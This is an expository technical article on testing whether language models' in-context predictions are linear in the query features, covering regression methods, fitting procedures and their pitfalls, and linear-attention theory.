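# When language models' in-context predictions are linear in the input features, and when they are not

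## In-context prediction and what it means for it to be linear

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of stored numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. In-context learning means making predictions from a task description, worked examples or both in the prompt, without changing the weights. In a typical example, a model sees a few pairs of French and English words and then translates the next French word. A prompt can also hold a row from a table of numbers, the kind of data that some of the oldest methods in statistics use to make predictions.

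Suppose a clinic has three measurements for each of its diabetic patients and wants a forecast of the disease. It could send a language model this prompt:

> Predict how far this patient's diabetes will have progressed in one year, on a scale from 0 to 10. Every feature value is a z-score. Age: 0.5. Body-mass index: 1.2. Blood pressure: −0.3. Reply with a single number.

Age, body-mass index and blood pressure are the features, the input quantities on which the prediction may depend. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value lies above or below the average, so this patient is a little older than most, a good deal heavier for their height, and has slightly low blood pressure. The row of three values without an outcome is the query. So far the prompt is description-only, meaning that it doesn't show how the features related to the outcome in other patients, and the model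 can rely only on its training. The clinic could add such evidence by placing lines like "Age: −1.0. Body-mass index: 0.4. Blood pressure: 0.8. Progression: 4.6" above the query. Each such line is a demonstration, a set of feature values with its known outcome, or label.

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) wrote prompts in a similar style for medical data and studied predictions with and without demonstrations. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) reserve the term "in-context learning" for prompts that contain input-output pairs. A wider sense that includes description-only prompts is more convenient here, because these prompts raise the same question about the form of the predictions.

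### The prompt as a function of the query

To make that question mathematical, Garg and colleagues hold the demonstrations fixed and vary only the query. The output is then a function of the query alone: in the clinic's case three numbers go in and one comes out. Other demonstrations, or another wording, give another function. (Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so strictly speaking the function is the average answer to a given query.)

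A linear predictor is a function of the form

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

where the x's are the query's features, b₀ is the intercept and the other b's are weights. These weights are a handful of coefficients and have nothing to do with the network's billions, although the two unfortunately share a name. With an intercept of 4 and weights of 0.2 for age, 1.0 for body-mass index and 0.5 for blood pressure, the patient above gets 4 + 0.1 + 1.2 − 0.15 = 5.15.

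The linear form is restrictive in two ways. An extra standard deviation of body-mass index adds 1.0 to the forecast whether the z-score rises from −2 to −1 or from 1 to 2, and it adds the same amount at every age. A predictor can therefore fail to be linear because a feature's effect depends on its own value or on the value of another feature. Converting the features to z-scores preserves linearity, since it only shifts and rescales each one, but taking logarithms would not. A patient with a z-score of 5 on all three features would get a forecast of 12.5 on a scale that stops at 10, so a model whose forecasts stay on the scale can follow this formula only over some range of queries, and any claim that it is linear applies only to that range.

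If the clinic asks for the probability p of a yes-or-no diagnosis, a weighted sum will soon fall below 0 or rise above 1. Logistic regression, the standard remedy, uses the weighted sum to predict the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which can take any value. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and a probability of 80% has a logit of ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding another 1.39 raises the probability to only about 94%, so the probability is not linear in the features even though the logit is. Capstick and colleagues therefore treat the weighted sum as the prediction itself when the outcome is a number, and as the logit when it is a class.

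### How the textbook methods choose their weights

Suppose a prompt contains three demonstrations with a single feature x and label y, where y is 1 at x = −1, 2 at x = 0, and 6 at x = 1. No straight line passes through all three points. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Because the x values average zero, the intercept is the mean label, 3, and the slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 5/2. The fitted line, 3 + 2.5x, misses the three labels by 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

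One justification for minimizing squared errors comes from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Rasmussen and Williams, in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes, start from the usual assumption that each label equals the linear function plus independent noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The probability density of an error e is then proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. The densities of independent errors multiply, so their exponents add, and the product is largest when the sum of the e² is smallest. With Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood therefore gives the same linear function as OLS.

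Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights towards zero. In the example, with the intercept left free, the slope becomes 5/(2 + λ), so λ = 2 halves it to 1.25. The penalty amounts to a prior belief that the weights are probably small. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) give the best λ as σ²/τ² when the true weights come from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, so noisier labels call for more shrinkage.

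A prompt often has fewer demonstrations than features, in which case infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. By convention, OLS uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ridge needs no such convention because its penalty makes the solution unique.

### Four claims in one word

"The model behaves linearly on this data" can mean at least four things.

1. The task is linear: in the world, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise.
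2. The model's predictions are linear in the query's features, with the rest of the prompt held fixed.
3. The predictions are linear in the demonstrations' labels: with every feature value held fixed, raising one label by a given amount always moves the prediction by the same amount.
4. The network internally carries out linear regression: it works out weights from the demonstrations and applies them to the query.

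Predictions can be linear in the input features even when the task is not. Suppose the true rule is y = x², and the demonstrations are at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with labels 0, 1, 4 and 9. OLS fits the line −1 + 3x, which predicts 14 at x = 5, where the true value is 25. Fitting a linear model to a nonlinear relationship is normal in applied statistics. *Two Great Questions from Last Lecture*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of income, which is almost certainly not a linear function of age and education but can still be regressed on them.

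Conversely, predictions can be nonlinear even when the task is linear. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, the demonstrations are at x = 0, 1 and 2, and the predictor copies the label of the nearest demonstration. It returns 2 for every query between 0.5 and 1.5, then jumps to 4 for queries above 1.5.

If a task's true rule is linear and a model's predictions are close to it over some range of queries, then the predictions are nearly linear over that range. Inaccurate predictions on a linear task may or may not be nearly linear.

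Linearity in the labels causes more confusion, partly because the terms are used inconsistently. In the earlier example with labels 1, 2 and 6, the OLS prediction at x = 1 is minus one sixth of the first label, plus one third of the second, plus five sixths of the third, which gives 5.5. The prediction is a weighted sum of labels. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression (and Classification)*, call every method of this kind a linear smoother and warn that the fitted function need not be linear in x, because the weights on the labels can depend on the query in any way. Rasmussen and Williams note that such a prediction is sometimes called a "linear predictor", a term that elsewhere means a weighted sum of features. They also describe polynomial regression, whose curves are not straight in x, as "linear in the parameters". Someone who wants to know how a forecast responds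 to a patient's blood pressure needs linearity in the query's features, not in the labels or parameters.

The claim about the network's internals is the hardest to establish, because we cannot settle it from predictions alone. The same least-squares line can come from a single matrix formula, from an update for each demonstration in turn, or from many small corrections to an initial guess. A network could also compute the right weights and then round the result to a whole number, so that the output is no longer linear. Akyürek and colleagues use one measure to compare outputs "regardless of the algorithm used to compute this output", and study the algorithm in separate experiments on the network's hidden states. A description-only prompt has no labels to regress on, so if the predictions still form a weighted sum, the weights must come from the description and from training.

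### Six predictors compared

Any method that makes a prediction from demonstrations and a query performs the same task as a language model with a prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes OLS as an in-context learner in this sense; neural networks differ in that their procedure is learned by training on many prompts. Textbook methods can therefore serve as reference points, and the table applies six of them to the three demonstrations above.

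| Predictor | Linear in the query's features? | Linear in the labels? | Predictions at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Yes | Yes | 3, 5.5, 8, 10.5 |
| Ridge (λ = 2) | Yes | Yes | 3, 4.25, 5.5, 6.75 |
| Lasso (λ = 4) | Yes | No | 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5 |
| Kernel regression | Generally no | Yes | 2.8, 4.2, 5.2, 5.7 |
| Gaussian-process regression | Generally no | Yes | 2.0, 3.0, 1.8, 0.4 |
| One-nearest-neighbour | No, piecewise constant | Yes | 2, 6, 6, 6 |

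*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, which minimises the squared errors while capping the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or equivalently while adding λ times that sum as a penalty. The prediction is still a weighted sum of features. But the absolute value has a kink at zero, so the solution is not linear in the labels, as the section *Shrinkage Methods* of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* explains. Halving all three labels halves the OLS prediction at x = 1, from 5.5 to 2.75, but reduces the lasso prediction from 4.5 to 1.75, which is less than half.

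Kernel regression averages the labels, giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble the query. The predictions in the table use a Gaussian kernel of width 1. As the query moves to the right, the demonstration with label 6 gets most of the weight, so the predictions level off below 6 while the OLS line keeps rising. One-nearest-neighbour regression copies the label of the closest demonstration, so its predictions stay flat and then jump when a different demonstration becomes the closest.

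Gaussian-process regression starts from a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel sets how strongly a function's values at any two inputs vary together, and then updates that distribution on the demonstrations. With the common squared-exponential kernel, a prior mean of zero and a noise variance of 1, its average prediction moves away from zero near the data and returns towards zero far from it, so it is not linear in the features. The table includes the word "generally" because a kernel that is the dot product of the two inputs turns the method into Bayesian linear regression, whose average prediction is linear in the features.

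All the entries for linearity in the labels assume that λ, the kernel and its width are fixed beforehand. If the labels are used to choose these settings, the prediction is no longer linear in the labels. We cannot tell from a language model's design which row it resembles, because attention, the operation that lets a network combine information from different parts of the prompt, can produce linear or non-linear predictions depending on its form.

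### What a linear answer would be worth

If a model's predictions for the clinic are linear, four numbers describe all of them over the range in question. A doctor can read those numbers and object if, for instance, a risk factor has a negative weight. Capstick and colleagues say clinicians trust linear models because each weight multiplies its feature directly, so its effect on the prediction is explicit. One can also fit OLS or ridge to the same demonstrations and check whether the language model arrives at similar weights or relies on information that the demonstrations do not contain.

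Linear predictions are not necessarily good ones, though. Rasmussen and Williams name simplicity and interpretability as the linear model's main virtues and limited flexibility as its main drawback. A language model that predicts linearly when the true relationship is nonlinear has the same virtues and the same drawback.

A model's implied weights, the coefficients of the linear function that best fits its predictions, also mean little if those predictions are not linear. Suppose a model's forecast were the product of age and blood pressure, both expressed as z-scores and independent of each other. The best-fitting linear function would give both features a weight of zero, although together they determine the forecast completely. The weights are therefore only as informative as the fit is close. The fit is measured by the approximation error, which is the mean squared difference between the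 model's predictions and those of the linear function fitted to them. This is different from the error against the true outcomes, so the line −1 + 3x on the quadratic task has an approximation error of exactly zero even though a line cannot match a quadratic everywhere.

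## How to test linearity by fitting a linear model to the predictions

The clinic can measure the approximation error without looking inside the network by sending many queries, recording the predictions, and fitting a linear model to them. The fit doesn't use true outcomes, so the queries can describe invented patients. Psychologists have long analysed human experts' judgements in much the same way, using what they call the lens model.

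### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt. The wording, the order of the features and any demonstrations stay the same throughout, and so do the version and settings of the language model. Each query goes in a separate request. If the clinic put twenty queries into one conversation, the earlier answers would become part of the prompt for the later ones, and the function under test would change along the way.
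2. Draw the query rows. The clinic chooses a range for each feature and draws N rows at random from it. It is convenient to draw each feature independently, because no fit can separate the effects of two features that always move together, and in real patients body-mass index and blood pressure often do.
3. Collect the predictions. A numerical forecast needs no conversion. A probability becomes a logit. Some replies may contain no usable number, and if most of these come from extreme queries, dropping them quietly narrows the range that the test covers.
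4. Fit a linear model to the N predictions by maximum likelihood. Its coefficients are the implied weights.
5. Compute the approximation error, the mean squared difference between the language model's predictions and the linear model's.

### Why maximum likelihood leads to least squares

Step 4 treats the language model's predictions as if they were labels, each equal to a linear function plus independent Gaussian noise. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the OLS weights here too. Call the prediction for the i-th query ŷᵢ, the linear model's value fᵢ and the variance of the noise s². The logarithm of the likelihood L is

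ln L = −(N/2) ln(2πs²) − (1/2s²) Σ(ŷᵢ − fᵢ)²

The weights appear only in the last sum, so the best weights don't depend on s². Setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero gives one linear equation per coefficient. The solution is b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀŷ, where X is the table of queries with an added column of ones for the intercept. A computer can calculate the weights directly from this formula, without searching.

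The same method gives an estimate of s². The derivative of ln L with respect to s² is zero when s² = (1/N) Σ(ŷᵢ − fᵢ)², which is the approximation error. Step 5 therefore estimates the variance of the noise by assuming that every deviation from the line is noise. If the predictions really follow a curve, the estimate also includes the deviations due to curvature, which causes most of the difficulties with the test.

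### Two measures for comparing learning algorithms

Akyürek and colleagues trained small transformers only on regression problems, then fitted linear models to the transformers' predictions. They defined two measures of similarity to find out which textbook method the predictions most resembled.

The squared prediction difference compares outputs. Let A(D)(x′) be the prediction that a method A makes for a query x′ after seeing the demonstrations D. For two methods the measure is

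SPD(A₁, A₂) = the average, over D and x′, of (A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))²

The implicit linear weight difference compares weights, and this is where the fitting comes in. For a given D, the experimenter draws a set of unlabelled test inputs, records a method's prediction ŷᵢ for each, and finds the weights ŵ that minimise Σ(ŷᵢ − w·x′ᵢ)², where w·x′ stands for the weighted sum of the features. There is no intercept, because the true functions in these experiments have none. The measure is

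ILWD(A₁, A₂) = the average, over D and the test inputs, of ‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖²

where the double bars mean the length of a vector, so that the squared length is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Methods such as ridge regression already have explicit weights, and for these Akyürek and colleagues skip the fit and use the actual values.

Neither measure tests linearity by itself. A transformer with a small SPD from OLS must be nearly linear, since OLS is, but a large SPD could come from a perfectly linear transformer with different weights. A small ILWD does not guarantee linearity, because the measure compares only the linear function closest to each predictor and ignores whatever that function does not capture.

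The two measures and the approximation error fit together neatly when the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, as they were in these experiments. Write the transformer's prediction as ŵ·x + r(x), where r(x) is whatever the closest linear function misses. With enough test inputs, least squares makes r uncorrelated with every feature. When we compare the transformer with a linear method that has weights w, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves

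average of (prediction − w·x)² = ‖ŵ − w‖² + average of r(x)²

The left-hand side is the squared prediction difference for one set of demonstrations, and the right-hand side contains the squared weight difference and the approximation error. A transformer's predictions can therefore differ from those of OLS because the transformer uses different weights or because it is not linear, and the fit shows how much of the difference is due to each.

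### The version for pretrained language models

The small transformers were close to OLS on both measures, and Akyürek and colleagues suggested applying the method to language models. Capstick and colleagues did something similar with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

Capstick and colleagues used many prompts because rephrasing a prompt can change a language model's answers. They wrote a task description in two parts, a system role with standing instructions and a user role with the request, and had a language model rephrase each part several times. Combining the ten versions of each part gave 100 prompts that should all mean the same thing.

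For each prompt, they generated 25 queries by drawing every feature value uniformly between −5 and 5, and collected the predictions. They converted the probabilities to logits and computed the maximum-likelihood weights in closed form. They did this five times per prompt, for a total of 500 fits and 12,500 predictions for a single task. They then repeated the procedure with 25 demonstrations from the dataset in the prompts, using five different sets of demonstrations. The fit was generally better without demonstrations.

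Capstick and colleagues treat the 500 sets of implied weights as a sample from the in-context prior when the prompts contain no demonstrations, and from the in-context posterior when they do. The weights vary partly because of the wording of the prompts, and partly because of randomness in the answers and in which 25 queries were drawn. Using more queries would reduce the second kind of variation. Comparing the five fits for each prompt helps separate the two kinds, because wording cannot explain the differences among those fits.

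The prompts include an instruction to predict with a linear model. A low error therefore shows that GPT-3.5 could follow this instruction on a given task, but not what it would have done without it. An easy way to find out is to send the same queries without the instruction and compare the two errors.

### Small errors from predictions that hardly move

Suppose the clinic tests three language models on a single feature, with queries at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

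| Predictor | Predictions at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Best-fitting line | Approximation error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.9, −2.1, 0.1, 1.9, 4.0 | 1.98x | 0.0072 | 0.999 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 | 1.2 + x | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 | 0.5 − 0.005x | 0.00015 | 0.25 |

For A, the predictions average zero, so the intercept is zero. The products of x and the prediction add up to 19.8 and the squares of x to 10, which gives a slope of 1.98. The line misses the five predictions by 0.06, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04. The squares of these errors add up to 0.036, so the mean squared error is 0.0072.

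B stays at zero until x = 0 and then rises by 2 per unit of x, so it is not linear over this range. C barely changes. Yet C is the most linear of the three by raw error, with an error 48 times smaller than A's. The approximation error is in squared units of the prediction, so anything that shrinks the predictions also shrinks the error. Dividing all of B's predictions by 100 would reduce its error to 0.000056 without removing the bend at x = 0.

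R² corrects for the units. It is 1 minus the ratio of the approximation error to the variance of the predictions, so it measures the share of their variation that the line accounts for. The variances are 7.848 for A, 2.56 for B and 0.0002 for C, and ranking the three by R² gives the order A, B, C.

Ranking by R² can also mislead. C is not strongly non-linear despite its R² of 0.25, because it is a constant with a little jitter, and a constant is a linear function with weights of zero. A low R² can mean that the predictions bend, or only that they hardly vary. B's R² of 0.78 would look respectable in many applied papers, although B ignores the feature over half the range. It is better to report the error, its square root and the variance of the predictions alongside R². The square roots, 0.085, 0.75 and 0.012, are in the units of the forecast, so a doctor can judge whether a typical miss of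 that size matters.

This problem arises in practice. For prompts without demonstrations on clinical tasks, Capstick and colleagues report, as in C, both low errors and implied weights that are often centred close to zero.

### Too few queries

Least squares chooses the weights to suit the very predictions on which it then computes the error, so the error comes out too small. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a language model's answers are pure noise with variance s², and the linear model has k coefficients, including the intercept. The fit forces the N misses to satisfy k equations: they must add up to zero and be uncorrelated with each feature. Only N − k of them can vary freely, and their expected sum of squares is s²(N − k). The expected approximation error on the fitted queries is therefore

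s²(N − k)/N

which falls to zero when k reaches N. Two points always lie on a line, and for the same reason a linear model with as many coefficients as queries will reproduce any answers whatsoever.

With N = 25 queries and ten features, the linear model has k = 11 coefficients including the intercept, so the expected error is 0.56s², a little over half the true noise. The fit also inflates R². If the answers are Gaussian noise unrelated to the features, the expected R² is (k − 1)/(N − 1), which here is 10/24, or 0.42.

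Capstick and colleagues measured the linear model's error on the same 25 queries they had fitted it to. Their breast cancer dataset has 30 features, so the model has 31 coefficients, including the intercept, and 25 queries are too few to determine them. Ordinary least squares would match any 25 predictions exactly, so an error above zero could come only from a different kind of fit or from numerical errors in trying to invert a singular matrix.

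The usual remedy is to fit the weights on one set of queries and measure the error on another. This held-out error is too high, because the weights have absorbed some noise from the first set. If the clinic collects fresh answers to the same query rows, the expected error is s²(N + k)/N, which is 1.44s² in the example with ten features. New rows give a slightly higher figure. The in-sample error is too low, at 0.56s² in the same example, but the gap shrinks as N grows. With 250 queries, the expected errors are 0.956s² in-sample and 1.044s² held-out, so it hardly matters which one the clinic reports. The clinic can run as many queries as it's willing to pay for, even though real patients with known outcomes are scarce.

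### Telling noise from curvature

An approximation error of 0.5 could mean that the predictions are nonlinear in the features, or that they are linear but the language model gives a slightly different answer each time. Sending every query several times can distinguish these cases, because differences between answers to the same query cannot come from the features.

Suppose the clinic sends each of the five queries four times, the table shows the average predictions, and answers to the same query have a variance of 0.04. Each average then has a variance of 0.01. If a predictor were truly linear, the fit to its averages should leave an error of about 0.01 × 3/5 = 0.006, by the formula above. An F test for lack of fit divides the observed error by this expected error. The ratio is 1.2 for A, whose error is 0.0072, and 93 for B, whose error is 0.56. A linear predictor with Gaussian noise would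 exceed 3.3 only one time in twenty, so noise alone could plausibly explain A's error but not B's.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, reduces the noise but also changes the function being tested. Capstick and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, where 0 means always choosing the most likely word. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "5" with probability 60% and "6" with probability 40%, for an average of 5.4. At a temperature of 0.1, it answers "5" about 98% of the time. As the query changes and "6" becomes the more likely answer, the reply jumps by almost a full point, whereas the average at a temperature of 1 would have risen gradually. A low temperature can therefore turn a linear function into a step function. To study the average prediction, the clinic should leave the temperature at 1 and average repeated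 answers, or compute the average directly from the model's word probabilities if the provider discloses them.

Averaging over different wordings carries the opposite risk. If each of 100 prompts makes the forecast jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold of blood pressure, and the thresholds are spread evenly over the range, then none of the 100 functions is close to linear, but their average rises in nearly a straight line. It is therefore safer to fit each wording separately, as Capstick and colleagues did, and average only afterwards.

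### Rivals to the straight line

Even if a linear model fits the predictions well, a nonlinear model might fit them better. The natural alternatives add squared features, which let a feature's effect grow or shrink across its range, and products of two features, which let the effect of one depend on the other. Adding terms can never raise the error on the queries used for fitting, so the comparison has to use the error on held-out queries.

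With only five queries, we can use leave-one-out testing. We fit each model to four predictions, use it to predict the fifth, and repeat for each of the five. The table gives the average squared error for a constant, a line, and a line with an added x² term.

| Predictor | Constant | Line | Line plus x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.3 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.08 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.00031 | 0.00046 | 0.00060 |

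For A, the line has the lowest error, and adding a squared term doubles the error because the term fits noise. For B, the squared term removes almost nine tenths of the error. An alternative model can show that the line is inadequate without being the true function, and B isn't actually a parabola. For C, the constant has the lowest error, so the slope that gave C its R² of 0.25 has no predictive value. We can conclude only that the predictions don't respond to the feature in any way that five queries can detect.

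With ten features, adding all ten squares and 45 pairwise products to the linear model raises the number of coefficients from 11 to 66, far more than 25 queries can support. But a clinic that suspects one particular interaction can test it with four well-chosen queries. In the earlier example with weights of 0.2 for age and 0.5 for blood pressure, a patient with average values gets a forecast of 4.0. Raising age alone by one standard deviation gives 4.2, and raising blood pressure alone by one standard deviation gives 4.5. If the predictor is linear, raising both must give 4.7. Once repeated queries have ruled out noise, any other forecast indicates an interaction between age and blood pressure.

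Squared and product terms will miss some nonlinear shapes, such as a narrow plateau in the middle of a feature's range. Plotting the linear model's residuals against each feature often reveals these shapes. A more flexible model, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees, can fit them without their shape being specified in advance, but it needs many queries.

### The range of the queries

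B is not linear between −2 and 2, but it can look linear if we test only part of that range. Testing only x = 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 2 and 4, which fit a line with a slope of 2 perfectly. Testing only −2, −1 and 0 also gives a perfect line, but with a slope of 0. Fitting a line over the full range gives a weight of 1, which is not the slope of B at any point.

If the predictor is not linear, the best-fitting line depends on where the queries fall. Suppose the predictions follow x³. The fitted weight is 0.6 when the queries are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 15 when they are spread evenly between −5 and 5. R² is 0.84 in both cases, which can look like a good linear fit and doesn't reveal the difference in weight. The test should therefore cover several query ranges and compare the weights as well as the errors.

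The range from −5 to 5 is very wide for z-scores. In Gaussian data, fewer than 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, while 60% of values drawn uniformly from this range do. With ten features, only about one query in 10,000 would have all its values within two standard deviations. The fits of Capstick and colleagues therefore describe how GPT-3.5 answers for patients unlike almost anyone in a clinic. Widely spaced points help estimate a slope more precisely, but extreme queries are also the most likely to hit the end of a scale, and a language model may treat a blood pressure five standard deviations above average as a typing error. Adding queries from patient records, with the outcomes removed, would show whether the weights hold for real patients, although correlated features will make the weights estimated from these queries less precise.

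If a feature has only two possible values, such as whether a patient smokes, the clinic should use those two values in its queries. Drawing the feature's z-score uniformly from −5 to 5 would produce queries about patients who cannot exist. Any function of a two-valued feature is linear in it, because a line can always pass through two points, so such a feature can make the predictions nonlinear only by interacting with other features.

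### Rounding and infinite logits

Language models tend to reply with round numbers. Rounding a linear prediction to a whole number adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, provided the predictions spread over several whole numbers. Repeated queries won't reveal this error, because the same prediction always rounds the same way, so it looks like a small but real departure from linearity. Asking for two decimal places usually makes the error negligible.

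Two decimal places are not enough for probabilities that will be converted to logits. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the logit by 0.04, but moving from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. The logit is 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. At two decimal places, 0.999 rounds to 1, which has an infinite logit, and a single infinite value makes the least-squares fit impossible.

These values are not rare. Suppose a model's logit is exactly 2x and it reports probabilities to two decimals. When x is above 2.65, the probability is above 0.995 and rounds to 1.00. When x is below −2.65, it rounds to 0.00, which has a logit of minus infinity. If the queries are drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, 47% of the answers are unusable.

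A common fix is to cap the probabilities, but the result then depends partly on the cap. In this example, the correct weight is 2. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 gives an implied weight of about 1.3, and limiting them to between 0.001 and 0.999 gives about 1.8. In both cases, the cap flattens the ends of a straight line in the logits and creates a sizeable approximation error.

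Narrowing the range of the queries avoids most of the trouble, as does asking for more decimals or for the odds. The clinic can also fit the logistic curve to the probabilities themselves, choosing the weights that minimise the sum of −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)] over the queries, where p is the language model's probability and q is the fitted one. This sum stays finite when p is 0 or 1, so the clinic doesn't have to cap or drop any answers. It can then report the typical gap between p and q in percentage points of patient risk. The gap between 0.99 and 0.999 is less than one percentage point, although it is more than two units on the logit scale.

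## Mathematical reasons for linear and non-linear predictions

Fitting a line to a language model's predictions shows how close to linear they are, but not why. Two kinds of mathematical argument offer reasons. The first is about which functions of the query a network can compute, given how the attention operation works. The second is about what an ideal predictor would answer, regardless of the network, given the demonstrations and some prior beliefs about the task. In both, predictions are exactly linear under certain conditions and usually curved when one of those conditions fails.

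### Linear attention

Transformers, the networks behind almost all language models, represent each position in a prompt as a vector, or list of numbers. An attention layer updates each vector by adding a weighted sum of information from other positions. The weights come from scores that measure how well two positions match. In a standard transformer, the softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Theorists often leave out this step and use the raw scores as weights, which is called linear attention and is much easier to analyse.

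Suppose each of n demonstrations fills one position with its features xᵢ and its label yᵢ, while the last position holds the query's features x and a zero where the label should be. The score for demonstration i is xᵀΓxᵢ, where Γ is a matrix that stays the same from prompt to prompt. If the layer copies only the labels and divides by n, the zero turns into

prediction = (1/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵀΓxᵢ) = xᵀ Γ (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

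Everything to the right of xᵀ depends only on the demonstrations, so it is a fixed vector of weights. The prediction is therefore linear in the query, regardless of the rule that produced the labels or the values in Γ. Even an untrained layer of this form would make linear predictions, though they would be inaccurate.

*Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) explains which Γ makes the predictions accurate. If the true rule is yᵢ = w·xᵢ, then (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ equals the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ multiplied by w. For features with mean zero, that average is approximately their covariance matrix, so Γ should be close to the inverse of that matrix. The prediction xᵀΓ(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ is then approximately x·w.

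For the earlier demonstrations at x = −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 2 and 6, the layer reproduces the OLS line, 3 + 2.5x, if it has a constant feature of 1 to supply an intercept and a diagonal Γ with entries 1 and 3/2. But OLS recalculates the inverse for every prompt, whereas Γ is fixed. If the next prompt has the same labels at x = −2, 0 and 2, the average of yx doubles, so the layer's slope rises to 5, while the OLS slope falls to 1.25. The layer's predictions are still linear in x, but their slope is four times the OLS slope.

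*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* contains a theorem about the Γ that training produces. For an idealised form of training on noiseless linear tasks, with N demonstrations per prompt and features of covariance Λ, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* gives

Γ = (Λ + Λ/N + tr(Λ)I/N)⁻¹

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the features' variances and I is the identity matrix. With one feature of variance 1 and N = 20, Γ is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Predictions then come out about 9% too small even if a later prompt contains thousands of demonstrations.

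### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It starts from some weights, finds the direction in which the error falls fastest, and takes a small step that way. For least squares, the error is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is (1/n) Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η leads to the weights (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Using them on the query gives xᵀ(ηI)(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is the linear-attention formula with Γ = ηI.

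In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked out the matrices an attention layer needs to perform a step of gradient descent, including a step that starts from nonzero weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on the random regression tasks it considers, the single layer of linear attention with the lowest expected error performs one such step.

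When Γ is not a multiple of the identity, the layer takes steps of different sizes in different directions. This helps if the features have different variances. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 4, a step from zero with the same step size in every direction inflates the second weight fourfold relative to the first, and a suitable Γ corrects this.

One step rarely reaches the least-squares solution, but a model with more layers can take more steps. In the example with labels 1, 2 and 6 and a step size of 1, the intercept reaches 3 after one step, while the slope goes from 0 to 1.67, 2.22 and 2.41 over three steps, approaching 2.5. The prediction in this case stays linear in the query's features as layers are added, because each layer multiplies the query's vector by a matrix that depends only on the demonstrations, and a product of matrices is a matrix.

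That argument holds only if the layer excludes the query's position from the weighted sum, as von Oswald and colleagues do in their construction. Linear attention is called "linear" because it has no softmax, and its predictions can still be non-linear in the query x. If the layer includes the query's position and carries the query's features into the label's place, the prediction gains a term (v·x)(xᵀΓx)/n, where v is another fixed vector. Because x appears three times in this term, the prediction becomes cubic in x.

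Real transformers also contain feed-forward networks, which transform each position's vector separately and non-linearly. If such a network first turns the features x into m(x), the attention layer can take its gradient step on m(x) instead. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the entries of m(x) and can follow almost any curve in x. Von Oswald and colleagues used this method to fit sine waves, and thought it unreasonable to explain the flexibility of large transformers by gradient descent on linear models.

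### Transformers built to run textbook methods

The exact formula for ridge regression requires inverting a matrix, but attention layers mostly multiply and add. Akyürek and colleagues avoided direct inversion by using the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse to include one more demonstration and needs only multiplications and one division. They proved that a fixed number of transformer layers can carry out one update, using vectors whose length grows as the square of the number of features. Stacking these groups of layers lets the transformer process the demonstrations one after another.

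*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the list to OLS, the lasso, logistic regression and gradient descent on small neural networks. Its transformers replace the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero, and need about one layer per gradient step. Some also choose a method to suit the prompt. One fits ridge regression with several values of λ to some of the demonstrations and keeps the value that best predicts the others. Because this choice depends only on the demonstrations, the prediction stays linear in the query. However, a transformer that runs gradient descent on a small neural network generally makes non-linear predictions.

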